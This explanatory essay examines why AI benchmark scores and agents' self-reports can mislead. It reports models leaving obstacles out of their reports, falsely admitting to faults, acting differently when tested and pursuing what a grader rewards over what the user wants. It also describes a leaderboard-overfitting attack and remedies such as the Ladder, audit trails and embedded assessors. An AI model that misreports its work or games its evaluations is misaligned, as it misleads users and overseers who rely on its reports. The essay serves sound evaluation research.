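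Models may accept accusations that aren't true. Every model received the complaint about copying, including two that hadn't copied anything, and neither of those two disputed it. Sonnet 5 tended to agree and criticise the examples that came closest to the test messages, while GPT-5 usually just replaced its examples. A model's admission can therefore be as unreliable as its report of success, especially when the question contains an accusation, so it is safer to ask "Did you complete every instruction?" than "Why did you skip the testing?"

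### Obstacles left out of the report

Developers now run their own tests for misleading reports by their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests of deception in coding and of how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. In the search test, the model can either report that it couldn't look something up or write as if it had. When OpenAI launched the model, it reported that deceptive behaviour had fallen sharply, but cautioned that its measure covered only one aspect of honesty.

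Progress was less even in the next release. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception", which suggests intent, but a model can also leave out an obstacle through carelessness.

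An agent can become more capable while its reports become less reliable. Suppose an older model completes 80 of 100 tasks and discloses the problem in 16 of the 20 it fails to complete. Its user gets 84 reports with no warning, and four of them, about 5%, are wrong. A newer model completes 88 tasks but discloses the problem in only four of the other 12. Its user gets 96 reports with no warning, and eight of them, about 8%, are wrong, so someone who trusts the reports will run into twice as many hidden failures with the newer model.

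OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, which is encouraging because adding instructions is much cheaper than retraining a model. Some caution is warranted, though, because in Greenblatt's experience Opus 4.5 often ignored firm instructions to finish its work. Businesses that build their own software around the new models would also have to write similar instructions themselves.

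The models' awareness of being tested makes the results harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of knowing when it was being evaluated. The model will leave out more in real use than these figures suggest if it reports more honestly when it suspects a test, but less if exam-like tasks bring out its worst behaviour, as they seem to have done with GPT-5.6 Sol.

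### Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year (by April 2027) the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main things limiting the models' usefulness, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Companies have a commercial reason to fix it, since customers dislike unfinished work. But Greenblatt thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist in tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

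The signs so far are mixed. Anthropic presented Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after the essay, as an improvement on many of these behaviours. OpenAI's figures on unmentioned obstacles worsened between September and November. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else, and reports that most feedback on the model was negative. This is a commentator's impression of another company's model, so it is only weak evidence about what Greenblatt saw in Claude.

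Standard tests may not settle the forecasts either, because the forecasts concern tasks as difficult for future models as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.6. A newer model could handle all the old tasks honestly because they are easy for it, and still oversell its work on harder ones. A fair comparison would need harder tasks for each new model and a count of misleading reports on each set. Greenblatt's essay has no such count for Opus 4.6, so even a careful test in April 2027 could be compared only with one user's recollections.

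## What would make published scores harder to inflate?

Developers can inflate a published score by resubmitting until it rises, training on the answers, testing many versions and publishing one, or relying on faulty marking. Each needs a different remedy, and most remedies fix only one problem.

### Reporting only clear improvements

A competitor who can submit to a leaderboard repeatedly can learn about its hidden answers from the scores alone. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that takes no skill. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. These sets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. The resulting entry will score about 61%, but the attacker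 would still get only 50% on new questions.

Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, limits how often teams can submit and uses a separate hidden test set for the final ranking. This protects the final result, but the public leaderboard can still be wrong while the competition runs.

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, gives competitors less to work with. The organiser chooses a margin, and the leaderboard treats every submission in the same way:

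1. Score the submission on the hidden questions.
2. Compare the result with the figure the leaderboard currently shows for that competitor.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and show it.
4. Otherwise, show the old figure again.

The first submission always gets a score. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a short run might look like this:

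| Submission | Score on hidden questions | Leaderboard shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 70% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 72% |
| 4 | 73.9% | 72% |
| 5 | 69.0% | 72% |
| 6 | 74.8% | 74% |

The fourth submission may really be better than the third, but it beats the displayed 72% by only 1.9 points, so the competitor gets the same response as for the much worse fifth submission. The Ladder's main drawback is that honest competitors also lose feedback on small improvements. An attacker who submits random answers loses far more feedback, because after a few lucky scores, hardly any others beat the displayed score by the required margin, which leaves little to combine.

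Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 questions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a significance test. Scores on the ordinary leaderboard became more inflated with every submission. The Ladder's error was no larger than the luckiest of the random submissions would produce by chance, about 2.6 points for 1,000 submissions.

They also prove a limit on the error. Let n be the number of hidden questions, t the number of submissions so far and η the margin. The probability that the displayed figure differs from the true accuracy of the best submission by more than ε + η is at most

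exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

With a well-chosen margin, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(tn)/n)^(1/3), where t is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. The attack on an ordinary leaderboard produces an error of the order of √(t/n), which grows much faster with the number of submissions. On a test of 4,000 questions, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises the bound on the Ladder's error by only about 13%.

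The guarantee covers the worst possible attacker, so it needs a very large test. To be 95% sure that the error stays within 5 points after 1,000 submissions, an organiser would need about 350,000 questions. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, like SWE-bench Verified, the formula can't rule out an error of 45 points. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the guarantee by adding randomness. Halving the guaranteed error then takes a little under six times as many questions, rather than eight times as many.

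When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. A few entries in the top ten changed places, but the differences between their scores weren't statistically significant. This suggests the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The replay doesn't show that the Ladder removes inflation in practice, because this competition had hardly any inflation and, as of 2015, Blum and Hardt hadn't tried the Ladder in a live competition.

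Competitors can also get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder has no effect on a model that saw the answers in training.

### Hidden and replaced questions

Organisers can stop a model from memorising the answers by keeping the questions secret or writing new ones after developers have finished training. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls leakage the most important pitfall in testing AI and recommends competitions as a remedy. In each competition, independent teams all attempt a new task during the same limited period. Ganhotra mentions LiveCodeBench, which sorts coding problems by date so a tester can use only those that appeared after a model's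 training data ended.

Secret test questions don't always stay secret. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, just as visitors to Chatbot Arena send their requests to the companies whose models they are judging. After the first test, the questions stay secret only if the company doesn't keep or use them.

Outsiders also have to trust whoever wrote the hidden test. OpenAI could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them, and a hidden benchmark might have just as many. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that evaluators share data on a representative subset of tasks and hold back the rest. Readers can then judge the quality of the tasks from that sample.

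New questions make progress harder to follow. Suppose model A scored 60% on last year's test and model B scores 55% on this year's. These scores can't be compared directly, so the tester has to run A on the new test too. If A gets 50%, B is ahead by five points. The tester still can't tell whether A dropped ten points because the new questions are harder or because it had memorised some of the old ones. And once a company withdraws the older model, the tester can't run it on the new test at all.

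Replacing a test may not help for long, either. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. However, both benchmarks had public tasks, so this is weaker evidence against hidden tests than against replacing one public test with another.

### Publishing every version tested

Neither the Ladder nor a hidden test stops a company from testing 27 versions of a model and announcing the best result. Singh and colleagues, who documented this on Chatbot Arena, made five recommendations to its operators:

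- Publish every score permanently, including those of unreleased versions.
- Set a public limit on private testing, such as three versions per developer at a time.
- Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, for example the bottom 30% of each.
- Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ratings, instead of favouring large companies' models.
- List every model removed from the leaderboard.

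In its 2025 reply, LMArena went some way towards only the last of these, by promising to mark retired models. It offered provisional scores, pending fresh votes, for developers who test more than ten versions at once, rather than a limit on private testing. These promises aren't evidence that the Arena's practice has changed.

Fresh votes correct for luck, but luck is a small part of the advantage. In the earlier example of 27 versions, LMArena's rule would remove about 4 points of the winner's 42-point lead over the average version. Testing only three versions would reduce that lead to about 18 points.

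The suggested limit applies only to versions tested at the same time, though, so a developer could test three, withdraw them and test another three. The limit therefore works only alongside the rule against withdrawing scores. With both rules in place, readers would also know how many attempts lay behind a rating. This would restore the protection in Milgrom's argument about the salesman, where buyers can draw the right conclusion from silence only if they know that the seller is withholding something.

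Singh and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to test a model anonymously before launch. A company might not want rivals to see the scores of its abandoned experiments, but the Arena could publish them after the launch. A harder problem is that developers could privately train a reward model on the Arena's votes, use it to compare 27 versions, and submit only the highest-scoring one, so that the public record would show a single attempt.

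### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes a broader rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would have to publish with it:

- how people reviewed the benchmark's tasks, and what they removed;
- any details that the tests require but the task descriptions leave out;
- what the organisers did to limit leaks of the answers;
- how much uncertainty remains; and
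- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is known to be cleaner.

The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders currently can't check at all.

The second score could change which model a buyer chooses. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, scoring 80%. OpenAI judged 82 of the tasks faulty. If one model solved 40 of those and the other solved 60, they score 86% and 81% on the other 418. The model that solved 60 may have relied more on memory. Outsiders can't make this comparison because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Some of the 418 tasks may also be faulty, since OpenAI looked closely only at hard ones.

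Parts of such a trail already exist. The organisers of SWE-bench publish logs of what each model did. According to NIST, when people discovered that models could exploit a project's saved history of changes, those logs let outsiders assess how much this had affected the leaderboard. With only the scores, they would have had to run every test again.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes a plan to have an AI judge examine every successful run for cheating. Agents on this benchmark have internet access, and some have looked up the solutions. Submitters can contest the judge's findings. The organisers also intend to release the judge so that developers can check their own work before submitting. Releasing it is fairer to honest developers, but others could use it to find out which kinds of cheating it misses.

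An audit trail takes a lot of work to produce. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each task that OpenAI's initial checks had flagged. Publishing the trail can also conflict with keeping the tests secret, because a list of the details they require would help developers train models to pass them.

Readers may also overlook a disclosure. A second score printed beside the first would be harder to miss than the notes in which OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned memorisation.

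Even a thoroughly audited benchmark can measure the wrong thing. The accountants who checked Meta's figures on harmful content, for example, examined the calculation but not the choice of measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks, often for poor documentation, contaminated data or tests that don't measure the ability their names suggest. The review can't show how common these faults are, because it deliberately collected critical papers.

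### Assessors inside the companies

A company could leave embarrassing results out of its audit trail without readers knowing, but someone with access to its internal records would have a better chance of finding them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, the non-profit that ran the studies of developers' productivity, would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

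OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers four organisations with narrower access: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

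Most of this work concerns the risks of AI models, so its effect on advertised benchmark scores will be indirect. Transluce's review is the most directly relevant, because it examines whether a company's tests measure what they are supposed to.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why assessors want to work inside the company. Outside testers have usually received only the finished model, shortly before release. They can't see how the company used earlier versions internally or what its monitoring missed, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

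The companies keep some control over what assessors publish. Anthropic can require what it calls narrow redactions to METR's reports, but it can't veto them, as Boero (2026) also emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

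"Narrow" redactions can still remove most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that confidential details might help competitors speed up their own work. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

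METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which limits the harm from the redactions. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

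Redactions don't always matter this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered all four companies, except where the report noted otherwise.

Delaying publication gives a company time to fix a problem before the public hears about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included such a delay in its principles for assessors in September. The case for delay is strong for security holes, because publishing them early would help attackers. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of such vulnerabilities, but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. If an assessor finds that a score is inflated, a delay mainly protects the company, since customers may buy the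 product before they find out.

Assessors also depend on the companies for access. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no shares in the company being evaluated. But an assessor without shares still needs the company's permission for future evaluations, and might soften a report to get it. Nobody has shown that this happened with METR or OpenAI's assessors, and METR's openness about Anthropic's redactions is some evidence against it.

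The company also decides how much access to offer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside assessors the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than he promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

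One early case shows how access to a company's private reports can help outside reviewers check its public claims. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR read a private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under two and said Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

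Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3. Checking the public figures alone wouldn't have revealed this, so the assessors narrowed a gap between what the company believed and what the public understood.

### The measurement trap

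Gasser and colleagues argue that better tests can't solve the problem permanently, a situation they call a *measurement trap*. Benchmarks and safety tests belong to the same competitive system as the models, so developers and models adapt to each new test. They think benchmarks that no longer work need to be replaced, but that each replacement will eventually stop working too.

They want oversight bodies to check regularly whether each measure still tracks what it was meant to. Warning signs include a sudden jump towards perfect scores, top models getting nearly the same scores, leaked answers, and scores that rise without any improvement in real use. They recommend measuring each quality separately, so that an improvement in one can't hide a decline in another, and using several evaluators with different incentives. They would also give every major benchmark a *sunset clause*, which makes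 it invalid after a set period unless someone shows that it still works.

METR's comparison of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of open-source maintainers is a good model for such a check. Suppose maintainers would merge 70% of the fixes that pass a benchmark's tests in one year, and only 50% two years later. The score would have become a worse guide to useful code, even if the tests hadn't changed. The organisers could retire the benchmark, or report the share of passing fixes that maintainers would merge alongside the score. But maintainers have to review hundreds of fixes by hand for each comparison, so repeating this for every benchmark would be expensive.

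Gasser and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call the decay of every metric inevitable. ImageNet's ranking of models, for example, stayed largely the same on new images. Quanta Magazine reports that Hardt, who has spent much of the past decade on these problems, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. A test could also stay useful for longer than its developers need it.

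Gasser and colleagues concede that existing institutions can't carry out their proposals, which haven't had a full trial. An organisation that checks benchmarks would need its own measures, and companies could learn to satisfy those too. Gasser and colleagues expect this, so they want the organisation to keep questioning its methods. They are less clear about who would pay for it, or what would make a company accept that its best score no longer counted.

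### Closing a gap or moving it

One problem with a benchmark can replace another, as happened with SWE-bench. OpenAI's first review made the scores a better guide to ability in 2024, but it couldn't stop later models from memorising the answers.

Hu and Tang's correction to winning scores is better evidence that a gap closed, because they checked it on questions that were not used to choose the winners. However, it corrects only for luck, and would not correct for memorised answers or an agent's misleading report.

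Organisers could test several of the other remedies in the same way. Kaggle could randomly assign half the teams in a competition to a Ladder leaderboard and the rest to an ordinary one, then compare each team's public score with its result on the final hidden set. To test audit trails, researchers could check whether the score on a benchmark's cleaner tasks predicts maintainers' decisions better than the headline score does. If it doesn't, the audit hasn't made the benchmark more useful for choosing a model.
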